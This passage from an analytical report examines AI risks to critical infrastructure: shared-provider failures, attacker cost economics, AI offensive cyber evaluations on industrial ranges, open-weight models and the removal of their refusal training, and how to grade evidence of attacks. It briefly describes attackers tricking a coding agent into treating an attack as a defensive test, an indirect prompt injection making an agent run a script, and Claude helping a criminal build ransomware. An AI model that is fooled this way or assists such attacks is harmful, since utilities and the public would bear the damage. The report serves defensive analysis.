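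The comparison with CrowdStrike has limits. If a provider's hosted assistant goes down, the operator's own computers normally keep running, and the provider can restore the service for everyone at once. A shared error may be harder to handle than an outage, because the service still appears to work. If an update made a maintenance model underestimate one type of bearing wear, every customer would keep receiving normal-looking reports with the same mistake in them. An attacker could cause such an error through the supply chain, but so could an ordinary training mistake.

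A small calculation shows what sharing changes. Ten operators each lose an AI service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. In one case they have separate providers that fail independently, and in the other they all share one provider. The average number of operators without the service at any moment is the same in both cases:

10 × 0.01 = 0.1

With separate providers, the chance that all ten are without it at once is

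0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is effectively zero. With one provider, the chance is 1%.

| Hours a year in which | Separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operator has no service | 838 | 88 |
| At least two have no service | 37 | 88 |
| All ten have no service | Effectively 0 | 88 |

Sharing an AI provider replaces many small AI outages with fewer outages that each affect more operators. This is worse when operators rely on each other for help. A utility that loses its forecasts can borrow a planner or buy power from a neighbour, but that is much harder if the neighbour has lost its forecasts too.

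A shared provider may still be the better choice if it is more reliable. With a provider that fails 0.1% of the time, each operator would lose about 9 hours of service a year instead of 88. All ten would lose those 9 hours together, so the choice depends on how much worse ten simultaneous outages are than ten separate ones. Ten small providers may also not be fully independent. If they rent computers from the same cloud company, their true risk would lie between the two columns.

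### AI's own dependence on infrastructure

AI data centres need electricity, communications links and, in many cases, water for cooling. ARI reports that most have only short-term backup power, and that even a data centre with power can't serve its users if its external fibre links are cut. They also face physical attack. According to ARI, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

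If an electricity company uses a hosted model to plan its recovery from a blackout, the blackout may cut off the model just when staff need it. The provider can often move the work to a data centre in another region, so the local communications links may be more vulnerable than the data centre.

Data centres can also cause problems for the grid that supplies them. If a cluster of large data centres disconnects at once to protect its equipment during a disturbance, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the region's power system.

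### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government designates certain sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, water and information technology. CISA has proposed four tests for adding another. The candidate must form a coherent sector, and its disruption must be one that would debilitate security, the economy or public health and safety. Existing rules must also be inadequate to manage the sector's risks, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

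ARI argues that AI passes all four tests. Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency, include it in national risk planning and bring it under federal incident-reporting rules. ARI stresses that a few companies supply models to many sectors, that no agency has enough authority to address the resulting risks, and that AI faces unusual threats such as the theft of model weights.

In 2024 the government declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The objection to a space sector applies at least as well to AI, since ARI's case for an AI sector rests on the presence of AI in almost every sector. ARI replies that space already had regulators, whereas AI has none with comparable authority.

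Supplier concentration is also less specific to AI than ARI suggests. CrowdStrike's customers depended on one supplier of ordinary software, and designating information technology as a critical sector did not prevent the outage.

The better argument for designation is that operators need to hear about each other's failures. A hospital that finds a fault in its vendor's model may have no way to warn other hospitals. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found no AI equivalent of the established channels for sharing cybersecurity information. They suggested using those channels for AI security, and considering a central body to analyse AI safety and security across sectors. Either step could bring some of the benefit of designation without creating a new sector.

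### The case for depending on AI

People also make mistakes without AI, and refusing to depend on it has drawbacks. Crichton and colleagues trace the use of AI to scan security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. No team could read all those logs by hand. Threat detection is still the most common use of AI in OT security, reported by 33.8% of respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey. In Cisco's survey, 87% of utilities expected AI to improve their cybersecurity, although expectations are weaker evidence than measured results.

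Medicine again has better measurements. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Automation bias may have caused some errors in the trial, but the benefits were clearly larger.

The trial and the mammography experiment are compatible. In the experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad advice. If the AI's advice were good in 95% of cases, they would be right in

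0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of them. A radiologist who managed 65% alone would do much better with the AI. But the remaining errors would be distributed differently. Unaided radiologists tend to make different mistakes, so a second reader can catch many of them. Radiologists who follow the same model tend to be wrong about the same images, and so do those at every other hospital that uses it.

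The balance also depends on what an operator would do without AI. A small water utility may have nobody watching its network at night, so even a mediocre detector could be an improvement. But it is also the least likely to have spare staff to keep practising the manual work.

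## How does wide access to capable models change who can attack?

Few criminals have thought small water utilities worth their time, which has protected even those with nobody watching the network at night. Capable AI models weaken that protection because attackers can use them to carry out parts of an attack with less effort, even if the utility itself uses no AI.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money gains on average from an attack when

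p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the money a successful attack would bring in, and C is the cost of trying, including the attacker's time and the risk of arrest.

Suppose an extortion attack on a utility costs $40,000 to prepare and carry out. A large utility might pay $2 million and a small one $100,000, but the attack is twice as likely to succeed against the small one because its defences are weaker. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

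| | Large utility | Small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Value of success (V) | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Average takings (p × V) | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Average profit if an attack costs $40,000 | $60,000 | −$30,000 |
| Average profit if an attack costs $4,000 | $96,000 | $6,000 |

A tenfold fall in cost makes attacking the large utility somewhat more attractive, but it turns an attack on the small one from a loss into a gain. To break even on the small utility, an attacker now needs a 4% chance of success, down from 40%. In a region with 5 large utilities and 200 small ones, the small ones would now offer attackers $1.2 million in total and the large ones $480,000.

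Unusual equipment has also protected operators. If only a dozen plants in the world use a certain control system, an attacker who spends months learning it has few other places to use that knowledge. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says this rarity no longer matters, because the work now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*).

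That was a figure of speech from someone who sells security services, but measured costs are also low. The research organisation RAND had earlier given novices and technically trained participants a set of hacking exercises, with up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Both groups almost never solved the harder exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, using instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The whole set cost less than $20. The exercises used prepared, undefended targets, so they show how cheap the technical work has become but not what a complete attack on a utility would cost.

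### Costs that a model does not remove

AI reduces only the cost of the work it can do. Suppose that half of the $40,000 goes on computer work, and the other half on getting into the plant's network, learning how the process runs and testing the attack on real equipment. If AI makes only the computer work ten times cheaper, the total cost becomes

$20,000 / 10 + $20,000 = $22,000

The small utility is then still a loss, by $12,000 on average, and it would remain one even if the computer work were free.

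Knowledge of the physical process may be the hardest of these things to get. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who set the valves of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. This was one of about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached any machinery, and they differed from the rest in how well the attacker understood it.

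Models are lowering this barrier too. Harry Thomas, a founder of the OT security company Frenos, told Alspach that attackers can now learn from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) reports that Dragos, another OT security company, has seen an intruder use commercial AI to identify an OT environment. But a manual describes a pump as the manufacturer sold it, not how a particular plant connected it or which interlock would stop it.

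The formula also works badly for attackers who don't want money. A government preparing for a war may spend millions on access to a plant that would never pay a ransom. Cheaper attacks let it prepare more at once, but it could already afford the targets it cared about most. The change is probably greater for people who had a motive but no skill, since they could not have afforded such an attack before. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann worries that hacktivists, who attack for political causes, can use AI to learn about industrial control from public drawings and manuals.

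The attacker's profit is also a poor measure of the victim's loss. Industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected traffic, so a clumsy attack that earns nothing may still interrupt the water supply. If cheap tools bring in many unskilled attackers, operators could suffer more disruption even if most attacks fail.

### What the AISI tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs some of the most informative public tests of advanced models' attack skill. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier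 projections*.

In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed "Cooling Tower", but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck on the office IT parts of the network, so the failure is not evidence that it lacked skill with industrial equipment.

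AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May in which a newer version of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. These rates are rough estimates because, with only ten attempts, three successes would be unsurprising for a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

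The ranges were easier to attack than a well-run utility in several ways. The model started with access to the network, no staff were watching for an intruder, and the usual defensive software was missing. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

A cheap tool lets an attacker keep trying, which helps most against an operator that doesn't notice the failed attempts. Five independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. If each failure also has a 50% chance of alerting staff, who then lock the attacker out, the chance of success within five attempts falls to about 46%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

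Some evidence suggests that operators who look for attacks by AI models would notice them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models against defences and found that the models left warning signals, varied greatly from run to run and were still far from reliable at complete attacks. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin partly disagrees, saying that agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

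These observations may not hold for long. AISI also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The estimate comes from self-contained exercises, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more, so it is least certain for the long tasks that matter most. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

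### A test on real industrial equipment

In October 2026 the US contractor Booz Allen published a test run in conditions closer to those of a working plant. Its laboratory network imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The company gave two leading models, which it declined to name, little more than the boundaries of the network, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models had no engineering documents, and a person had to approve any step that exploited a weakness or moved equipment.

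Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that frontier models achieved all eight attack goals. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the machinery in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

This network's firewalls, separation between zones and security software on individual computers slowed the models down, flagged unusual activity or blocked particular actions. In one run, a setting on the equipment stopped the models from starting the motor remotely. The models often found another route. One of the best was through a single supervisory server, which already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices. Dividing a network into zones protects it much less if one machine can command everything.

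Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits when operators are alarmed. Moving a robotic arm is also easier than making a chemical process fail in a chosen way. Still, the models learned a good deal about unfamiliar equipment by examining it. That is a reason to expect some of the OT knowledge included in the second half of the $40,000 to become cheaper too.

### The Frenos study

Frenos, Thomas's company, tested whether models could plan an attack on industrial systems such as those that monitor water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company gave 10 unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps to a given objective. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

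| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The 2,520 plans were part of 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 asked for a single decision and 576 were simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

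The study tested attack plans but did not carry them out. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that it had not shown that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. An experienced attacker could probably repair a plan with a missing step, while a novice might not notice the gap, so the plans may be more useful to people who already have some skill. Frenos also supplied the target information, so the models did not have to gather it, which can take a real attacker a long time.

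Some features of the test may have lowered the scores. Thomas said the researchers used relatively simple software to guide the models, and a better set-up could have helped the models do more. A model might also have scored low because it refused to cooperate, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which models Frenos tested. Like Booz Allen, Frenos sells protection against the threat it measured.

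The wide spread in results matters as much as the 90%, because three models that Frenos placed at the frontier did worse than the best foreign open-weight model. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it can plan an industrial attack.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can log requests, block dangerous ones, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Anthropic has used its analysis of how attackers misuse its models to improve the systems that detect misuse.

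Attackers can get around this oversight. In one case, they misled a commercial coding agent into treating an attack as a defensive security test. The provider can still close an attacker's account later and give the account's records to investigators. However, a person who runs an open-weight model on private computers has no account to close and leaves no usage logs with a provider.

Developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. They can also keep and share copies even if the developer later regrets the release. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for the most capable models. It also lists benefits of open weights. The most useful for a utility may be the ability to run a model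 on its own premises, without sending network diagrams to a vendor or depending on an outside connection.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February, but on the longer cyber ranges it only matched one from the previous November. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

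Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, fits the estimate. In joint tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the most capable US models 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot has since released its weights (TechInformed).

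Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models continued to lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match it between August and November. AISI warns against such projections because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in capability, which open-weight developers may take longer to repeat. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to security knowledge than to reliability over a long operation.

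For a criminal, the practical lag may be shorter than the measured lag. The joint evaluation tested US closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. If a closed model blocks an attacker's request, a weaker open-weight model that answers it may be more useful.

Model prices matter little in an attack on a single target. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, while the other costs in the example were $20,000. Lower prices mainly help someone who wants to attack hundreds of targets. Hardware is a more serious obstacle than price. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many users will have to rent machines from a company that may keep its own records.

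### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models, and they often get the best ones first. According to Epoch AI, participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, received the stronger version of Mythos Preview. Dragos used its access to test its own OT security product. When a vendor finds and fixes a flaw before attackers have a comparable model, all its customers can benefit.

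Models have also found serious flaws in systems that competent people already maintained. Several found and exploited critical weaknesses in AISI's live systems, and its engineers have since fixed them. A UK government exercise that used AI to examine the public sector's openly published code produced 407 security findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. At AISI, reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, although many were unreliable and an experienced engineer had to check them. Vendors therefore have an advantage, because outsiders usually can't read an industrial controller's source code.

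Low cost can also help defenders of rare equipment. Wieczorek argues that a security company could never justify building protection for a system with only 12 copies in the world, but that AI agents now make this affordable.

Wide access may favour attackers because plants can be slow to fix known flaws. A plant may be able to install updates only when it shuts down for maintenance. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months. If plants shut down once a year, at times spread evenly over the year, two-thirds of them would still lack a given update after four months and about 40% after seven. Many plants might therefore still be exposed when open-weight models become able to find a flaw that only the best closed models could find when the vendor fixed it.

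Releasing an update can increase the risk to plants that haven't installed it yet, because an attacker can use AI to compare the old and new software and work out what the vendor fixed. Equipment that the vendor no longer supports may never receive a fix. Many operators also lack the money and staff to test updates safely.

Models may also be worse at noticing attacks than at making them. Security Today (2026) reports that the security company Simbian asked 11 models to find the traces of an attack in realistic computer records, and none reached the company's pass mark. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average. This was a vendor's test from April, and newer models may do better. Sperisen and colleagues point out that most other tests measure only attack skill and leave out any help defenders get from AI.

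Attackers often don't depend on newly discovered flaws, so slow patching doesn't settle the argument. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary functions. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for a security vendor, told Alspach that much of what he sees in OT requires nothing new, and that AI mainly increases the number and speed of routine attacks. Operators can fix many of the weaknesses these attacks use without updating any software.

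Wider access to capable models is therefore likely to help some defenders more than others. A large equipment vendor with early access, its own source code and engineers to check the results has a good chance of gaining more than its attackers do. A small utility gets few of these benefits directly, and it is the kind of target that becomes worth attacking when attacks get cheaper. Several programmes to reduce small utilities' costs began in the autumn of 2026, backed by the White House, AI companies and security organisations. Even without them, a utility that can't patch an old controller can usually change its default password, disconnect it from the internet and set it so that nobody can start the motor remotely.

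## How do analysts tell a theoretical threat from a realised one?

An operator with a limited budget needs to know which attacks have happened and which exist only in research. For example, an equation shows that false meter readings can pass a grid's residual test, researchers extracted data from Copilot with a single email, and criminals spread malicious versions of LiteLLM. Only the LiteLLM attack is known to have had victims, though a headline could call any of the three an AI attack.

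### Three grades of evidence

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has graded the "maturity" of its techniques since September 2025, when MITRE defined maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The three maturity labels were unchanged in the July 2026 data (MITRE ATLAS, 2026).

| Grade | Evidence required | Example from the July 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | "Journals and Conference Proceedings": using published papers to learn how an organisation's AI works |
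| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system | "Datasets": collecting public data that the victim uses, or data that resembles it |
| Realised | A threat actor used it in a real incident | "Acquire Public AI Artifacts": collecting public software, data or model files to prepare an attack |

The grades reflect how well people have documented a technique's use, not how difficult it is or how much harm it can do. Reading journals, for example, has the lowest grade even though almost anyone can do it.

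A broad technique can also have a higher grade than one of its varieties. Collecting datasets is one way of acquiring public AI artifacts, but ATLAS grades it lower. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as realised but indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text arrives through a document or web page, as only demonstrated. The site's examples of the indirect kind include an exercise from February 2026, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make an AI agent run a malicious script. Indirect injection is the main danger for a utility's maintenance assistant, so an analyst who looked up only the general entry would overestimate the evidence for that danger.

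The grades also cover victims of every kind. If a criminal uses a technique against a bank, the technique is graded as realised, even if nobody has tried it on a water utility. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by maturity. This is a convenient starting point, but the operator still has to work out what the grade would be for its own kind of system.

### Two judgements about every case

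A grade describes a technique. To describe a particular case, an analyst has to judge separately what part AI played and how far the attack went.

AI may have played no part in an attack, or it may have played one or more of three roles. It may have assisted a human attacker, for example by writing a deceptive email or explaining a piece of equipment. It may have executed part of the attack, choosing and carrying out steps itself. It may also have been the target, if the attacker manipulated a model that the victim used.

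An attack may exist only in research. A real attacker may get no further than gathering information about the target (reconnaissance), or may gain access to an account or network. The attacker may then try to control equipment, and may finally cause a physical effect, such as stopping a pump.

| Case | AI's part | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | None | Physical effect |
| EchoLeak | Target | Research |
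| Booz Allen's laboratory test | Execution | Research |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Execution | Access |
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | None known | Access |

Booz Allen's models moved a real robotic arm, but the company owned the arm and had approved the test, so the case remains research. There is no sign that the criminals behind the LiteLLM compromise manipulated a model, though the case resembles an AI attack because the library connects applications to language models.

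Analysts need both judgements because ATLAS's highest grade, "realised", covers a wide range of attacks. A technique gets that grade whether a criminal used it to look around an office network or to flood a town.

### What evidence settles each judgement?

Recovered artefacts, such as malicious programs or altered documents, are good evidence of what somebody built. If a program contains instructions for a language model, its author clearly meant it to use one, but the program alone doesn't show that anyone ran it against a victim. Code or emails that look as if a model wrote them are much weaker evidence of AI use, since people write tidy code and fluent emails too.

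A model provider's logs are the best evidence of whether a model only assisted an attacker or carried out the attack itself, because they can show the attacker's requests, the model's replies and how often a person stepped in. But they usually don't show whether a command worked on the victim's network, and a provider has no logs of an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer. Outsiders can rarely inspect the logs, which is part of the dispute over GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

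The victim's network logs, historian database and stored controller programs can show how far the intruder got. They seldom show whether a person or an AI agent sent a particular command, although hundreds of well-chosen commands in a minute would suggest an agent.

A case is much stronger when the provider's records and the victim's records agree. Independent confirmation adds most when it comes from someone who has examined the evidence and has nothing to sell. News articles that all repeat one company's announcement count as a single source.

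### The gap between papers and practice

Many attacks on AI systems remain at the lowest grade partly because researchers and criminals work under different conditions. Many published attacks find the most damaging change to a model's inputs by calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would alter the output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers get past AI systems with simpler tactics. The water experiments fit this argument, because an attacker who controlled every sensor could hide an attack by replaying old readings.

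*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks with answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attacks could apply to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would be hard to get in practice.

These findings suggest that papers overstate the danger. Thapa and colleagues compare research with conditions at infrastructure operators and find gaps that can also make papers understate it, because real defenders are worse off than those in experiments.

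| Gap | What research tends to assume | What operators face |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Researchers measure new attack abilities in controlled settings | Staff have to validate, escalate and approve each response |
| Visibility | Defenders can inspect the data, the model and its components | Vendors control the AI and reveal little about its origins |
| Scope | The system has clear boundaries | Failures can pass to other systems and sectors |
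| Oversight | A person supervises the AI | That person may lack the information or authority to overrule it |
| Capacity | Skilled staff and mature tools are available | Operators have to build up both while keeping the service running |

The tempo gap affects how to read claims about defences. Researchers usually report how accurately or quickly a detector recognises an attack. Thapa and colleagues would instead measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in one second, but staff need 30 minutes to check it and get permission to disconnect a server. The intrusion in Booz Allen's test took 16 minutes, so this response would have come too late despite the fast alarm.

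Thapa and colleagues found the strongest evidence for attacks in which AI assists a person or works semi-autonomously, and weaker evidence for AI that compromises infrastructure on its own. Their structured search for sources ended in January 2026, before models completed AISI's industrial range or reached Booz Allen's controllers. Those demonstrations strengthen the evidence that AI can carry out such attacks, but they don't show that criminals are carrying them out.

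### PromptLock: a real program without victims

In 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found ransomware on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to CyberScoop, this program contained instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model to inspect files, copy data out and write ransom notes. ESET called it PromptLock and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware.

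Two days later, ESET learned that the program was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. Infosecurity Magazine updated its article to explain that the program was first thought to be criminal because ESET had not known where it came from.

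ESET had been more careful than this may suggest, but its doubts were less memorable than the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware". Its researchers told CyberScoop at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, and that they knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded it. Tom's Hardware reports that ESET also noticed that the sample had no working destructive functions.

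The recovered program showed that a model would carry out steps of the attack, so AI's part was execution. But it was not evidence that the attack had a victim, and the case never went beyond research. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, notes that the prototype had caused no actual harm.

Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) quotes ESET's researchers as agreeing that PromptLock was a proof of concept, while still calling the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if "ransomware" describes what a program is built to do, but many readers will take a "case" of ransomware to mean that somebody attacked a victim.

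The prototype is still relevant to infrastructure operators. NYU said that its simulation went through all four phases of an attack on personal computers, company servers and industrial control systems. The method is therefore more than speculation, but a simulation run by its inventors is weak evidence of how it would perform against a defended plant.

NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later observed malware that used language models in real attacks, so dismissing the whole idea because of the mistake would also have been wrong. The Infosecurity Magazine article that needed the update also described a criminal who had used Anthropic's Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. Claude assisted the criminal rather than acting on its own, but this was still real criminal use.

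### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven" in its subtitle. They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

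The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up exactly to the total:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

The count therefore includes every recorded attack by each group. If a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would count, including those that involved no AI. Attacks by groups that have used AI are a much larger category than attacks driven by AI, but the paper's summary doesn't distinguish between them.

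The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also thin. For four of the eight, including the two largest, the paper cites CISA advisories, none of which mentions AI (Gooding, 2025). These four groups account for 1,707 attacks, about three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven total. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title warns that the group was "poised" to use AI in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread in 2017 by following fixed instructions.

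Security researchers publicly criticised the paper that autumn. Techzine reports that critics could not see how the team had established that the attacks involved AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The attacks were real, but the claim about AI's part in them was mistaken. Safe Security also had a commercial interest, as many companies in this field do, but readers could have found the main problem by checking what the 80.83% counted. The withdrawal doesn't show that the true share was small. Some of these groups may well have used AI to write emails or code, but nobody could work out how often from the paper's data.

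### Why silence is weak evidence

A threat can be real even if no attack has been reported, because several things have to happen before an attack on an AI system becomes public. Analysts who have seen claims about threats turn out to be unfounded may wrongly dismiss every unreported threat.

Analysts can classify a threat as realised only after someone notices an attack. If an attacker corrupts a water utility's demand forecast and the reservoir runs low, staff may record it as a bad forecast. Thapa and colleagues find that security teams often lack the expertise to recognise when someone has manipulated a model, and that few operators have response plans for AI incidents. Few respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey had mapped their critical AI-driven decisions. If an operator doesn't know that an AI system made a decision, it is unlikely to investigate that decision.

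To reconstruct what happened to an assistant, investigators then need records, which may include the exact model version, the request, the retrieved documents, the answer and the assistant's permissions at the time. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators preserve all of these as evidence, just as they would preserve a compromised computer. Many systems don't keep these records, and when a vendor hosts the model, some of them belong to the vendor.

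Finally, somebody has to disclose the result. Operators may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, protect a police investigation, or keep the details from helping the next attacker. A contract may also stop them from discussing a vendor's product.

### The rule of three

Even perfect reporting would leave some uncertainty about the risk. Suppose 100 utilities each use an AI assistant for a year and none of the assistants is compromised. The risk might be zero, or the utilities might have been lucky.

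If each utility has the same independent chance p of a compromise during the year, the chance that n utilities have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 utilities, the bound is about 3% a year. If 5,000 utilities used such assistants, a 3% rate would mean about 150 compromises a year.

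The rule assumes that every compromise comes to light. If only a share d of them does, the bound on the true rate rises to about

3 / (n × d)

If 100 utilities have reported no compromises, and one in ten compromises gets reported, the upper bound on the share of utilities compromised is 30%. If only 3% of compromises become known, the bound rises to 100%, and we can't infer anything about the true rate from the lack of reports.

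The trials also have to be independent. If all 100 utilities use the same vendor's model, and the main danger is that someone compromises the vendor, the year amounts to something closer to one trial than to 100. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for a single trial, but the full equation gives an upper bound of 95%.

A further problem is that attackers adapt. A quiet year in which criminals had weaker models is poor evidence about the next year, when they have better ones. An attacker who has planted a backdoor may also be saving it for a war or a large ransom. The rule therefore works well for dice rolls and random equipment faults, but badly for an opponent who chooses when to act.

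Blackouts and flooded streets attract attention, so a lack of reports is reasonable evidence that attackers rarely cause them. It is much weaker evidence that reconnaissance or document theft is rare, because these are easier to hide. Even after a very visible attack, AI's role can remain hidden, because investigators may restore the service without finding out whether the attacker used a model.

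### What US operators have to report

The United States is close to requiring more incident reports. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, and the final terms and start date were not public (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

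Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, though some already have to report to other federal agencies.

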